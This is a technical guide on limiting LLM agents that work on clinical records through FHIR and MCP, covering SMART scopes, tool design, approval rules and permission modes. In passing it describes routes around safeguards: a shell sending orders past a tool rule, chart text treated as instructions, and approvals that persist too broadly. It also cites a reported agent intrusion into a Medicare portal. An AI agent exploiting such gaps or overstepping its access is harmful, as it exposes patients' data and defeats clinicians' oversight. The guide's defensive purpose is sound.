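# Deploying LLM agents with access to clinical records and terminology servers: permissions, timeouts and turn limits

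## What a clinical agent connects to and which settings limit it

A clinical agent is a language model that works on patient records by repeatedly calling software tools and reading their results until it finishes or is stopped. Its tools may search laboratory results, read medication lists, look up medical codes, and draft or place orders. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls and enforces limits on them. Permissions prevent the agent from reaching records or taking actions outside its task. Timeouts limit how long the harness waits for a call, an approval or a whole session. Turn limits end a loop that keeps running without reaching an answer.

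Health organizations already use such agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, conducted for the digital security company Imprivata. It found that 28% of organizations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. It also found that 72% of respondents reported deployments without formal IT approval, but this figure may overstate the problem. The question covered AI tools as well as agents, and *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) gives the fuller wording, "at least sometimes", so a single unapproved transcription app could be enough for a yes. Imprivata also has a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells software that controls what AI agents can access.

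Unapproved tools do cause harm, though. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an automated meeting assistant joined a hospital physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital.

### The agent loop

The AI company Anthropic documents the loop that its own toolkit for building agents runs. Other harnesses differ in detail, but the cycle is much the same:

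1. The model receives the prompt, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool.
2. It replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. At this point nothing has happened in the patient's record.
3. The harness checks each call against its rules, then runs it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve.
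4. The harness adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which starts again from step 2. When the model replies without a tool call, the loop ends and that reply is the final answer.

Blocking a call does not end the run. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

A turn is one pass through the loop and may include several tool calls. Other sources define the word differently, so a turn limit copied from one system to another may not mean the same thing. OpenAI's *Running agents* uses "turn" for an entire run, from the user's request to the final answer. In *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), the results column headed "turns" gives the average number of tool calls.

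PhysicianBench also shows why the difference between text and tool calls matters. Liu and colleagues built 100 tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and gave models 14 tools for working in a realistic record system. GPT-5.5, the best of the twelve models they ran in spring 2026, completed 46% of tasks in a single attempt. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, it was usually because they wrote the right action in the note but never created the order. A final answer that reports a drafted order is therefore poor evidence that the order exists. The tool call log is better evidence, and the record itself is more reliable than the log.

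### Record servers, MCP and terminology servers

Most of an agent's clinical data comes from a record server that uses FHIR, the common standard for exchanging health records. FHIR divides a record into typed pieces called resources. An Observation holds a laboratory result or vital sign, a Condition holds a diagnosis, and a MedicationRequest holds a prescription. A ServiceRequest orders a test or referral. Software reads resources with a GET request and creates them with a POST request. This request asks for one fictional patient's laboratory results since June:

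```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=ex-204&category=laboratory&date=ge2026-06-01
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
```

The response, cut here to a single result, is a bundle of matching resources:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Bundle",
  "type": "searchset",
  "entry": [{
    "resource": {
      "resourceType": "Observation",
      "status": "final",
      "code": {"coding": [{
        "code": "2823-3",
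        "display": "Potassium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma"
      }]},
      "effectiveDateTime": "2026-12-01",
      "valueQuantity": {"value": 5.9, "unit": "mmol/L"}
    }
  }]
}
```

Oracle's *Get a list of observations* shows the same kind of bundle from a commercial record system. The access token in the request identifies the caller, and its scopes determine which kinds of record the caller may read or write. The server run by Elation, a record vendor, returns an error if a request lacks valid credentials.

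A harness can send FHIR requests directly, or it can go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to external tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a host application that runs one client for each server it connects to. Servers can offer tools, which are functions to run, as well as data sources and prompt templates. (MCP calls the data sources "resources", which has nothing to do with FHIR resources.) A call to a laboratory search tool might look like this:

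```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_lab_results",
    "arguments": {"patient": "ex-204", "since": "2026-06-01"}
  }
}
```

The server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "2026-12-01: potassium 5.9 mmol/L (LOINC 2823-3)"
    }],
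    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The format follows Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) but omits a block of metadata that every real request must carry. When the agent calls the tool, the MCP server attaches the token and sends the FHIR request shown earlier. In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs*, Ehtesham, Singh and Kumar (2025) built an open-source system that works this way, with the record server's address and credentials in a configuration file. They used synthetic patients, so their work shows that the connection is feasible but provides little evidence of how an agent behaves with real charts.

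Model Context Protocol (2026) made the protocol stateless in its July release. A server can no longer use an earlier request to identify the caller or the session's patient, so each call has to include the credentials and the patient identifier. Servers can also issue handles, which are identifiers for use in later calls. Under the specification's design guidance, a handle is only a name, and the server should check the caller's authorization every time. The same reasoning applies to patient identifiers, so a caller who supplies "ex-204" should still have to be authorized to open that chart.

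A terminology server answers questions about medical codes. HL7, the organization that publishes FHIR, defines it as a service that lets health software use codes without expertise in the systems behind them. Those systems include LOINC for laboratory tests and SNOMED CT for diagnoses and other clinical concepts. This request looks up the code from the potassium result:

```
GET [base]/CodeSystem/loinc/$lookup?code=2823-3
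```

The response gives the code's meaning and the version of LOINC that the server used:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Parameters",
  "parameter": [
    {"name": "name", "valueString": "LOINC"},
    {"name": "version", "valueString": "2.82"},
    {"name": "display",
     "valueString": "Potassium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma"}
  ]
}
```

(The short name "loinc" in the address varies from server to server, so HL7 recommends giving the code system's full identifier instead.)

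An agent needs this service because similar codes refer to different tests. Besides 2823-3, HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support* lists one code for potassium in serum or plasma by mass, another for potassium inside red blood cells, and others for second and third specimens. A model that produces a code without looking it up can easily give a real code for the wrong test. Local names add to the problem. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, for example, lists a potassium test as POTAS and maps it to 2823-3.

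Terminology servers generally hold no patient information, and some do not authenticate callers. HL7 still recommends encryption, because an observer who sees which codes a clinic looks up may be able to infer facts about its patients.

### A worked example: a high potassium result

Suppose a clinic's agent reviews the patient above, whose potassium is 5.9 mmol/L. The usual upper limit is around 5, and a high level can disturb the heart's rhythm. The patient takes lisinopril, for blood pressure, and spironolactone, a diuretic, and both can raise potassium. The result could also be false, since red blood cells that burst in the sample release potassium into it. For that reason laboratories reject damaged specimens (the Newfoundland and Labrador listing specifies "No hemolyzed specimens"), and a repeat test is a sensible next step. The agent gathers the facts and prepares that step for a clinician,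 in seven calls:

| Call | Turn | Request | Server | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Laboratory results since June (Observation) | Record | Read |
| 2 | 1 | Current medicines (MedicationRequest) | Record | Read |
| 3 | 1 | Diagnoses (Condition) | Record | Read |
| 4 | 2 | Search for serum potassium tests | Terminology | Read |
| 5 | 3 | Look up code 2823-3 | Terminology | Read |
| 6 | 4 | Draft an order for a repeat test (ServiceRequest) | Record | Write |
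| 7 | 4 | Draft a message to the patient (Communication) | Record | Write |

In the fifth turn, the model makes no calls and writes a summary for the clinician. This is a short job compared with the PhysicianBench tasks, which took 27 calls on average. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 100 turns for each task.

The clinic still has several decisions to make. The token used for calls 1 to 3 could give access to one chart or every chart in the practice, and the reads could run automatically or wait for someone to approve them. Call 1 might return six results or six hundred. If the terminology server hangs on call 4, the agent needs a way to continue or give up. If the reply to call 6 gets lost and the harness sends the call again, the patient may end up with two orders. The clinic also has to say who must release the order and the message. A note in the chart may contain text that the model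 treats as an instruction.

### Enforced limits and prompt instructions

Prompt instructions such as "read only this patient's chart", "never place an order without approval" and "finish within ten steps" are the easiest limits to set. They are useful because they influence which calls the model proposes, but they do not change which calls the harness will run. Anthropic makes this distinction for Claude Code, its coding agent, whose permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model".

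Instructions can also be lost during a long session. When a conversation nears the model's text limit, Anthropic's toolkit replaces older messages with a summary, which may leave out specific early instructions. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness sends again with every request. The model then receives the rules each time, but it can still fail to follow them.

Suppose that in call 6 the model classifies the case as urgent and tries to place an active order instead of a draft. The order goes through if the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt, whereas a harness rule that blocks active orders stops the call regardless of the model's reasoning. But the rule covers only the route it names. In guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont notes that file tools and shell commands reach the same files by separate paths, and that a control on one path does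 not automatically cover the other. Similarly, a clinical agent with both an ordering tool and a general command line could bypass the rule on the ordering tool by sending the POST request from the command line, if it can read the access token.

A limit at the record server closes that route, because the server refuses any request to create an order if the token lacks that permission, however the request arrives. A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions describes such boundaries as limits that "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". In the lecture's examples the operating system enforces these limits; for patient data, the record server does. But the clinic's agent needs some write access to save its drafts, and a server that checks only the type of record will accept harmful drafts along with sensible ones. The clinic therefore needs the server to limit what the agent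 can do, and the harness or a clinician to judge individual calls within those limits.

The MCP specification requires servers to implement access controls and validate inputs, but it only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, and it leaves the design of any approval screen to the application. A clinic therefore cannot tell from a vendor's claim of MCP support whether a clinician will see a given tool call before it runs.

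Turn limits and timeouts also work only if the harness enforces them. The harness counts turns itself, so a turn limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to finish within ten steps. Without a limit, Anthropic's loop runs until the model finishes. A run that reaches its limit ends with an error and no final answer. An approval request in OpenAI's toolkit instead pauses the run, which later resumes from the same state. In the potassium example, a limit of three turns would stop the agent before it drafted anything. A limit of four would leave an order and a patient message in the record but no summary telling the clinician they were there.

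## Choosing which records and tools the agent can reach

An agent's reach depends on its access token, which limits the requests the record server will accept, and its list of tools, which limits the requests the model can make. For the potassium review, the agent only has to read one patient's laboratory results, medicines and diagnoses, and save two drafts, so any further access adds risk without helping the job.

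### From login to a checked FHIR request

Outside software usually gets into a record system through SMART on FHIR. HL7's *SMART App Launch* (2023) builds it on OAuth 2.0, a general web standard that lets a user give a program part of their access without sharing a password. Suppose a fictional clinician, Dr. Lee, starts the agent from inside the chart of patient ex-204. The launch chapter of HL7's *SMART App Launch* sets out the sequence:

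1. The clinic registers the agent with the record system once, including the exact addresses to which the system may send replies.
2. Dr. Lee logs in, opens the chart and starts the agent. The record system gives the harness an identifier that stands for this session and its patient.
3. The harness sends that identifier to the authorization server, with the scopes it wants and the address of the FHIR server it intends to use.
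4. The authorization server applies the organization's rules, may ask Dr. Lee to approve, and returns a code that usually expires within about a minute.
5. The harness exchanges the code for an access token. The reply lists the scopes actually granted, which may differ from those requested, and can include the patient's identifier.
6. The harness, or an MCP server working for it, attaches the token to each FHIR request. The FHIR server checks that the token is still valid, that its scopes cover the requested resource, and that the authorization names this server.

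The model takes no part in these steps. It doesn't need to see the token and shouldn't, because anyone who holds the token can use it. HL7 recommends that access tokens last no longer than an hour. A harness can also request a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. The `online_access` scope allows this only while the user remains online, while `offline_access` also allows it after the user has left. The potassium review takes minutes, so it doesn't need a refresh token.

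The sequence fixes the patient at launch. If Dr. Lee switches to another chart while the agent is working, SMART does not update the agent, and the agent's drafts still go to ex-204. Any screen that displays those drafts should therefore show the patient's name prominently.

### Scopes for the potassium review

A SMART scope has up to four parts:

```
(patient | user | system) / ResourceType . cruds [ ?filter ]
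```

The first part sets whose records the token covers. A `patient/` scope covers one patient, a `user/` scope covers the records open to the person who authorized the agent, and a `system/` scope covers whatever data the organization has configured for an automated client. The resource type comes next, with `*` for all types. The letters stand for create, read, update, delete and search, and the optional filter narrows the scope further. Here is a broad scope for the example, followed by a narrow one:

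```
user/*.cruds
patient/Observation.rs?category=[category-system]|laboratory
```

(The text in square brackets stands for the full identifier of FHIR's list of observation categories.)

With the broad scope, the agent could read any chart that Dr. Lee can read and delete any diagnosis that Dr. Lee can delete. It could not go further than that, since scopes "can't grant the application any access that they themselves do not have", as Health Intersections' *#FHIR DevDays* (2019) puts it, referring to the users. The narrow scope allows the agent to read and search laboratory results for ex-204 and nothing else. The whole job needs five scopes:

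```
patient/Observation.rs?category=[category-system]|laboratory
patient/MedicationRequest.rs
patient/Condition.rs
patient/ServiceRequest.c
patient/Communication.c
```

Not every server will accept this list. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which sets the baseline for US record systems, requires the laboratory filter and the read and search scopes for medicines, diagnoses and orders. It leaves write scopes optional, and its list has no entry for Communication. A clinic's vendor may take draft orders through FHIR but handle patient messages through a separate interface with its own permissions.

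Even the narrow scope allows more than the request needs. The request is for results "since June", but the scope has no date limit, so the agent could retrieve twenty years of results. The laboratory category also includes HIV and genetic tests. SMART's syntax permits a filter on a single test code, but US Core requires support only for filters by category. `patient/ServiceRequest.c` lets the agent create both draft and active orders, so another control has to distinguish between them.

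Scopes for the same resource type add together. If someone grants `patient/Observation.rs` for another feature and leaves the laboratory scope in place, the token covers every observation and the laboratory filter has no effect. Scopes that are too narrow are harder to notice. When a server leaves out records that the token does not cover, the model may mistake a partial list for a complete one and report that the patient has no recent blood pressure reading. US Core advises apps to compare the scopes they receive with those they requested. The harness should do this before the first turn and, if any scopes are missing, either stop or tell the model what is missing.

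The terminology server needs none of these scopes, and it should never receive the record server's token. HL7 similarly advises that software should not send the token when it follows a link in a patient record to a different server.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Scopes describe the access, and the token's identity determines whose permissions the server checks and whose name goes in the log. There are three common arrangements:

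| Identity | What it permits | Log entry for one potassium result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's identity | Whatever Dr. Lee may do, narrowed by any scopes | Dr. Lee read the result |
| Agent's own service account | Whatever the clinic configured for the account, possibly every chart | The potassium agent read the result |
| Token naming both | Whatever Dr. Lee may do, narrowed by scopes and by rules for the agent | The potassium agent read the result for Dr. Lee |

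An agent that runs under the clinician's identity is bound by the clinician's existing access rules. If Dr. Lee cannot open a restricted psychiatric chart, neither can the agent. However, the audit log may not distinguish the agent's reading from Dr. Lee's. With `offline_access`, the log could show Dr. Lee opening charts at three in the morning, when only the agent was running. A SMART launch is still much better than giving the agent Dr. Lee's password, because the authorization server can identify which registered program requested the token. Whether the audit log keeps that detail depends on the vendor.

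A service account separates the agent's activity from the clinician's, but it can also let the clinician bypass their own access limits. If the account can open a psychiatric chart that the clinician cannot, the clinician only has to ask the agent about it. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists as a common error the failure to pass the user's identity to the systems behind the tools, which means every call runs with the agent's permissions. Fire Arrow's *MCP for FHIR*, a vendor's white paper, calls this the most common failure in identity handling, though it gives no figures, and recommends rejecting any request that names no user. The mistake is easy to make, since an MCP server with one set of credentials in a configuration file, like the open-source system Ehtesham and colleagues built, has this weakness unless someone adds the user's identity to each request.

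The third arrangement avoids both problems. OAuth's token exchange standard lets a server issue a token with one field for the user and another for the program acting on the user's behalf. The main contents might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "dr-lee",
  "act": {"sub": "potassium-agent"},
  "patient": "ex-204",
  "scope": "patient/Condition.rs patient/ServiceRequest.c"
}
```

In Fire Arrow's design, the record server checks each request against the user's permissions and logs the identities of both the user and the agent. The clinic can add stricter rules for the agent, so that Dr. Lee may sign orders but the agent may only draft them for her or him. SMART leaves the format of access tokens to whoever issues them, so a buyer has to ask whether the vendor's tokens and log identify both the user and the agent.

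When a clinician starts the work, the best choice is a token that names both the clinician and the agent, if the record system supports it. A SMART launch under the clinician's identity is a reasonable second choice. A nightly review of new potassium results has no clinician present, so it needs a service account with `system/` scopes. The clinic can still limit each run by having a small conventional program hold the broad credential, find the new abnormal results and start a separate agent run for each patient, with tools that work only on that patient's chart. A mistake by the model then affects one chart, though a flaw in the program could still expose every chart.

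### Standards for agent identity are unfinished

SMART 2.2.0, the current published version, defines one kind of client for apps with a user and another for automated services without one. An agent can use either, but neither was designed for a program that chooses its own next request. A US government page, *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, describes identity, authorization and delegation for agents as "still evolving", with discussions under way to align them with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

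*SMART Permission Tickets*, a new draft at version 0.1.0 that is not an authorized HL7 publication, describes a ticket that limits the scopes a program can receive. The record holder grants only scopes that appear in both the ticket and the program's request, then applies its own policy. A ticket can leave out a whole type of record, such as clinical notes, so that a person reviews each release. Another new draft, HL7's AI Transparency on FHIR, labels data that AI has influenced, which helps later readers identify the agent's work but doesn't control what the agent may open. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) presents a walkthrough of that draft and a rollout in German outpatient care.

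In a February concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to delegate a person's authority to an agent, and how to grant least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions a task will need. Their possible test cases covered office work, security and software development, but no clinical work. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST (2026) finalized its guidance on protecting access tokens in September, and on October 27 it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject. NIST plans to conclude the work with a practice guide that includes worked implementations.

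The American Medical Association also released a governance framework for agents in October. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, attributes this and other industry efforts to the absence of federal regulation. For now, a clinic deploying an agent has to combine established standards, mainly SMART and OAuth, and write its own rules for delegation. It would be sensible to keep those rules in the authorization server or a gateway, where staff can change them without rebuilding the agent.

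### Tools that allow one action

The token for the potassium review permits the creation of any ServiceRequest for ex-204, which includes an active order for surgery. Tool design can remove most of that unwanted freedom. Consider a general tool:

```
create_resource(resource_type, content)
```

The model supplies the entire record, so it chooses the patient, the status and the code, and it can get any of them wrong. A narrow tool asks only for what the model has to decide:

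```json
{
  "name": "draft_lab_order",
  "description": "Draft a laboratory order for the current patient.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "loinc_code": {"type": "string"},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 300}
    },
    "required": ["loinc_code", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

When the model calls this tool, the MCP server builds the FHIR record itself. It takes the patient from the session, sets the status to `draft` and checks the code against the tests the clinic allows:

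```json
{
  "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
  "status": "draft",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/ex-204"},
  "code": {"coding": [{"code": "2823-3"}]},
  "reasonCode": [{"text": "Repeat of potassium 5.9 mmol/L"}]
}
```

The model cannot use this tool to place an active order or write to another chart, because the tool has no argument for either. The model can still request the wrong test from the allowed list or give a poor reason. Fire Arrow also recommends narrow tools, such as `record_blood_pressure`, over general ones, such as `fhir_create`.

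Narrow tools also help with reads. A tool called `recent_lab_results` can fix the date range that the scope left open. Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data* points out that a server that ignores a search filter it does not recognize returns more records than the caller asked for. A narrow tool can check the results and discard the extra records before the model sees them.

Narrow tools have drawbacks. Someone has to build and maintain each one, and AWS says an agent with hundreds of them is more likely to choose the wrong one. Tools that return one field at a time force the agent to make dozens of calls. Fire Arrow suggests a summary tool for the common case and separate tools for detail. These vendors base their advice on experience, not controlled comparisons. The potassium agent could manage with seven tools, one for each call in its job.

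A check outside the model should also decide whether this user and this agent may call a tool. AWS describes a gateway that refuses every call unless a rule permits it. The rules can compare the patient in the token with the patient in the tool's arguments. A `LOG_ONLY` mode records the calls the rules would have blocked but lets them through. This helps find mistakes in the rules, but it offers no protection, so the mode should be used only in tests with synthetic patients.

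Read tools can withhold names, addresses and record numbers, and a separate tool can return them. The agent doesn't need the patient's name to decide whether a potassium of 5.9 is dangerous. Health Samurai describes a proxy that withholds identifying details by cutting names to initials, masking record numbers, removing addresses and shortening birth dates to the year. With a separate identifier tool, an agent that needs a name has to call that tool, and the call gets its own log entry and can have its own approval rule. The message to ex-204 may not need even this call, since the harness can insert the name after the model has written the text.

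When the tool masks a patient's identity, it should return an age and not just a birth year, because normal potassium ranges are different for newborns. Masking structured fields does not remove names from free-text notes, and a rare diagnosis can identify a person without a name. Health Samurai therefore presents masking as an extra safeguard, not as legal de-identification. Masking also makes the model more likely to miss a mix-up between two patients. The clinician who reviews the drafts should still see the full identity.

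### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford Health Care put several of these choices into practice in ChatEHR, which it launched in the summer of 2025. Medical staff open it inside the hospital's record system and ask questions about a patient's chart. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes the design. The chat screen takes the user's credentials and the current patient from the record system, so staff do not log in again or type a patient number. They can narrow the date range and the data sources before they start.

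When a user asks a question, the chat screen calls a function built for that purpose on a central server. The server fetches the data through a FHIR service for reading records and sends it to a language model through a gateway that Stanford runs. Traffic to every company's models passes through that gateway, so Stanford controls access and keeps logs in one place. The platform also supports several automated workflows, each with functions for its own task.

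The model in ChatEHR's chat has less freedom than the potassium agent would have. Stanford's server makes the data requests, and the chat answers questions but doesn't write to the chart, so an error appears in an answer that a clinician can check, though the clinician can still act on a wrong answer. Stanford HAI's account comes from the people who built the system and reports no measurements of improper access. It also does not state whether the record server checks each read against the individual user's permissions or trusts the platform to do so. A hospital copying the design should settle that point first, because if the server relies on the platform, a fault there could expose charts that the user is not allowed to open.

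### What privacy law requires

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires health care organizations to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the protected health information needed for a given purpose. The standard exempts disclosures to, and requests by, a health care provider for treatment. The exemption applies if Dr. Lee's agent requests patient ex-204's records from another hospital for treatment.

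The treatment exemption mentions only disclosures and requests, so it does not cover the clinic's agent reading the clinic's own records, which the rule classes as a use. The clinic has to identify which staff need which kinds of information for their work and limit their access accordingly. Its policy may give treating clinicians the whole chart if the policy explains why they need it. Sending the chart to an outside company that runs the model is a disclosure, but the exemption does not appear to cover it because the company is not a health care provider. The clinic needs a contract with the company, called a business associate agreement, and a reason for the amount of information it sends. Narrow scopes and masked identifiers help justify that amount.

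The same agent might later check charts for billing or quality reports, which the treatment exemption doesn't cover. Registering the agent separately for each purpose, with separate scopes, makes it easier to show which access served which purpose.

HIPAA's audit-control rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information. The rule doesn't list the fields a log must contain or mention agents, so it doesn't explicitly require a log to name both the agent and the clinician. SMART doesn't add that requirement, because HL7 places HIPAA's auditing requirements outside the specification. Another HIPAA provision requires a unique identifier for each user, which is hard to reconcile with letting software log in with a clinician's password. For auditing, the record server's log matters more than the agent's final answer, since an agent can retrieve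 patient identifiers that don't appear in its answer.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is "necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing. Unlike HIPAA's standard, this principle has no general exemption for treatment. A clinician may have good reason to open a full chart, but the organization must be able to show why the agent also needed it.

### Where scopes stop applying

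A scope controls what the agent can request from the record server, but not what happens to the data after the server replies. For example, `patient/Observation.rs` permits the agent to read a potassium result, but doesn't determine whether the harness may keep the conversation for a year, whether the model's provider may store a copy, or whether anyone may train a model on it. Health Samurai calls these use questions rather than access questions, and argues that FHIR has no adequate way to express the answers. Permission, a resource proposed for the next version of FHIR, would begin to address this, but it is still in ballot.

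For now, clinics have to rely on contracts and settings to determine how long a model provider keeps inputs, in which countries it processes them and whether it trains on them. A clinic should know all three before connecting an agent to real charts. Training needs particular attention because a company can delete a stored copy of a record but cannot reliably remove what a model has learned from it. The clinic's own transcripts also need a retention limit and access rules, since they may contain everything the agent read. Health Samurai notes that HIPAA usually stops applying when a record reaches a consumer chatbot, which leaves the record covered by consumer protection law and a mix of state laws.

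General-purpose tools give the agent another way to bypass scopes. A web search tool sends the model's search terms to an outside company. A query such as "potassium 5.9 lisinopril spironolactone kidney transplant", followed by the name of a small town, might identify the patient, and the request would not pass through the record server. A shell, or general command line, can get around a rule on the ordering tool and can also read saved exports and other programs' files. On a hospital network, it may connect to databases that do not use SMART at all. If the model treats text hidden in a chart as an instruction, it could use either tool to send data out.

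An agent with open internet access can also affect other organizations. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, although officials believed it had accessed no personal information.

The potassium agent needs neither tool, so the clinic should leave both out. If another agent needs drug information from the web, the clinic can give it a tool that searches one approved reference by medicine name and doesn't accept free text. If an agent has to run code, for example to produce a statistical report, the clinic can give it an isolated machine with no access tokens, no route to the hospital network and only the data the task needs.

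## Choosing which reads run without approval

For each call that the potassium agent's token and tools permit, the clinic has to decide whether the harness runs it immediately, holds it for a person to approve, or refuses it. Every read copies patient information to the model, though some vendors advise running all reads immediately because they change nothing in the record. In an experiment published in 2026, agents sometimes fetched identifiers they did not need and then left them out of their answers.

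### Allow, ask and deny rules

The permission rules in Claude Code also work in Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents, so a clinic could use them directly. Anthropic describes three kinds. An allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule prompts a person, and a deny rule blocks the call. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A more specific rule gets no priority. Suppose a clinic writes these two rules for its record server:

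```
deny    mcp__record__*
allow   mcp__record__recent_lab_results
```

The clinic probably meant to block everything except laboratory results, but the first rule blocks those too. The usual fix is to allow the required tools by name and choose a mode that blocks everything else.

Rules for MCP tools match the tool's name. Claude Code skips any MCP rule in a settings file that adds a condition on the arguments, so an allow rule for a tool called `get_chart` approves it for every patient the token can reach. This is another reason to build tools that take the patient from the session. If approval has to depend on the arguments, the clinic can check them in a hook, a small program that the harness runs before each call.

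Developers can easily put the patient check in the wrong place. Anthropic's toolkit also accepts an approval function, `canUseTool`, but the harness uses it only when no earlier step has approved or denied the call. Anthropic warns that auto-approved tools never reach this function. If a developer writes the patient check there and then adds an allow rule for the same tool, the check no longer runs for that tool, and the developer usually doesn't notice. Hooks still run for auto-approved calls.

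### How long an approval lasts

When the harness prompts for approval, the user's answer may apply to one call, the rest of the session or all later sessions. Claude Code can save approval of a shell command permanently for a project, while approval of a file edit ends with the session.

AWS's *Human-in-the-loop constructs for agentic workflows in healthcare and life sciences*, by Pierre de Malliard, describes an example agent that can look up a patient's name without approval. Before the agent reads vital signs or medical conditions, the harness pauses and the user answers "y" to approve once, "n" to refuse or "t" to trust the tool until the session ends.

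The code has two versions of this check, and they store the "t" differently:

| Version | Name under which the code stores the approval | Effect when the session moves to a second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the agent loop | `get_patient_vitals-approval` | The tool runs without a prompt |
| Check inside the tool | `[action]-[patient]-approval` | The user gets a new prompt |

In the first version, a clinician who trusts the vital signs tool while reviewing ex-204 also approves it for every other patient in that session. The clinician has no reason to expect this, because the prompt showed only one patient's identifier. The second version avoids this and also refuses anyone whose role is not physician. For clinical reads, an approval should never cover more than one patient.

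Strands Agents, the framework behind the Amazon example, now includes an approval handler. Session-long trust is off by default, and developers can exclude specific tools from it so that those tools always require approval. Trusting a tool disables any check the developer has added on its arguments for the rest of the session. For example, a clinic might require approval for any request for more than a year of results, but once a user answers "t" to trust the tool, the agent could request twenty years without a prompt.

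### Modes that approve or refuse everything else

A permission mode sets what happens to calls that the rules leave open. Anthropic offers several, of which four matter most here:

| Mode | A call that needs approval and matches no rule |
|---|---|
| Manual | The harness asks a person |
| Auto | A second model reviews the call and allows or blocks it |
| Don't ask | The harness refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | The harness runs it, with a few exceptions |

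In bypass mode, the list of allowed tools no longer restricts the agent. If a developer allows only the laboratory tool and then turns on bypass mode, the agent can call all its tools except those covered by a deny or ask rule.

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions. Organizations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration start in Manual mode, but their users can still switch to auto or bypass mode unless an administrator disables those modes. Auto mode gives little protection against unnecessary file reads because the second model doesn't review ordinary ones, such as an agent opening a chart that someone had exported to the project folder.

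For an agent that runs unattended, "don't ask" is the safest of the four options. It still allows some calls that never need approval, such as file reads in the working folder and read-only shell commands, so the clinic has to remove those tools separately.

### Who supplies MCP's read-only and destructive labels

A harness can also decide from labels attached to each tool. MCP defines four labels about a tool's behavior, all optional:

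| Label | Meaning when true | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or content | True |

The developer of an MCP server supplies its labels, and the protocol does not check them. A server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway, according to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The defaults for missing labels are cautious, but the blog post reports that many servers omit labels and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

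A false label does the most harm when it makes the harness skip an approval prompt. If an unknown server labels a tool as destructive, the harness can safely act on the label, because a mistake only leads to an unnecessary prompt. The harness should not automatically approve a tool because the same server labels it read-only. If the clinic wrote the server itself, the labels are a reasonable starting point. For any other server, staff should test each tool and write a rule for it by name.

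Even an accurate `readOnlyHint` label doesn't show how sensitive a tool's data is, which is what a clinic most needs to know. A tool that returns a patient's name, address and insurance number and one that looks up the LOINC code for potassium both correctly carry `readOnlyHint: true`, because neither changes anything. In March, five proposals for further labels were open, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote after finding gaps in production. A clinic that runs both the server and the harness can already add its own sensitivity field to each tool's metadata, although off-the-shelf clients will ignore it.

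### Why an approval can outlive a change to the tool

Claude Code's rules and Strands' session trust both identify a tool by its name, but the server can change what the tool does without renaming it. Suppose a clinic allows `recent_lab_results` after checking that it returns test names, dates and values. Six months later, the vendor adds the patient's name and address to each result. The old approval still applies, so the agent receives identifiers that nobody approved.

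An MCP client keeps a copy of the server's tool list for a stated time, such as five minutes. Model Context Protocol (2026) shows the server sending a notice if the list changes sooner, after which the client discards its copy and fetches the list again. Model Context Protocol only recommends this notice, and only for servers that have advertised the feature. Fetching a new list also doesn't cancel an approval that the harness stored earlier. And if the vendor changes the code behind a tool but not its description, the list stays the same, so the server has no list change to announce.

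A clinic can close part of this gap by storing a fingerprint of the tool's definition with each approval and suspending the approval when the fingerprint changes. To catch changes in the code, the clinic also has to keep the server on a fixed version and test the tool's actual output before each upgrade.

### Are reads safe because they change nothing?

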